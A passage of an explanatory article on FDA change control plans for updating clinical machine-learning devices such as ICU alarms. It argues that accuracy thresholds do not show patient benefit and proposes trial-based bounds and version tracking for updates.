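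In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain an intensive-care alarm. If the update significantly reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original's, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The manufacturer would need another application to claim that the alarm can predict instability before it begins, because the plan did not cover that use.

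These criteria do not show whether patients benefit. In Chen and Oberst's simulation, replacing model CD with model AB would raise sensitivity from 41% to 59% and reduce the share of alerts that are false from 45% to 20%, yet survival would fall from 56.9% to 48.1%. The trial's bounds for model AB include 56.9%, so they would not prove the harm, but the hospital could see from them that a benefit was far from certain.

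In its general recommendations, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess possible harm and to plan how they will monitor safety and performance after release. It also asks how they will track adverse events for different updates, whether a database test is enough or users need to try the device, and when they would return to an earlier version. It does not ask them to show that each update improves patients' outcomes, or to compare outcomes with those under the previous version. Adverse-event reports can reveal a dangerous fault, but without a comparison group they are unlikely to show that an alert has become slightly less useful.

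Joshi and colleagues argue that change control plans should be based on how a tool affects clinically relevant outcomes, as well as on device performance. Requiring a new trial for every update would defeat the purpose of such a plan. Instead, a plan could require manufacturers to use an earlier trial to calculate bounds on each update's effect, and to run another randomised comparison if the worst case were unacceptable. An update that added alerts for many new patients would usually need that comparison, though one that only removed alerts might often pass without it.

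Hospitals can prepare for model updates by recording which version produced each output. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users what they have changed and how the device currently performs. Before accepting an update, a hospital could also ask the manufacturer to run both versions on the hospital's stored trial records, since an accuracy summary does not show which patients would gain or lose an alert.
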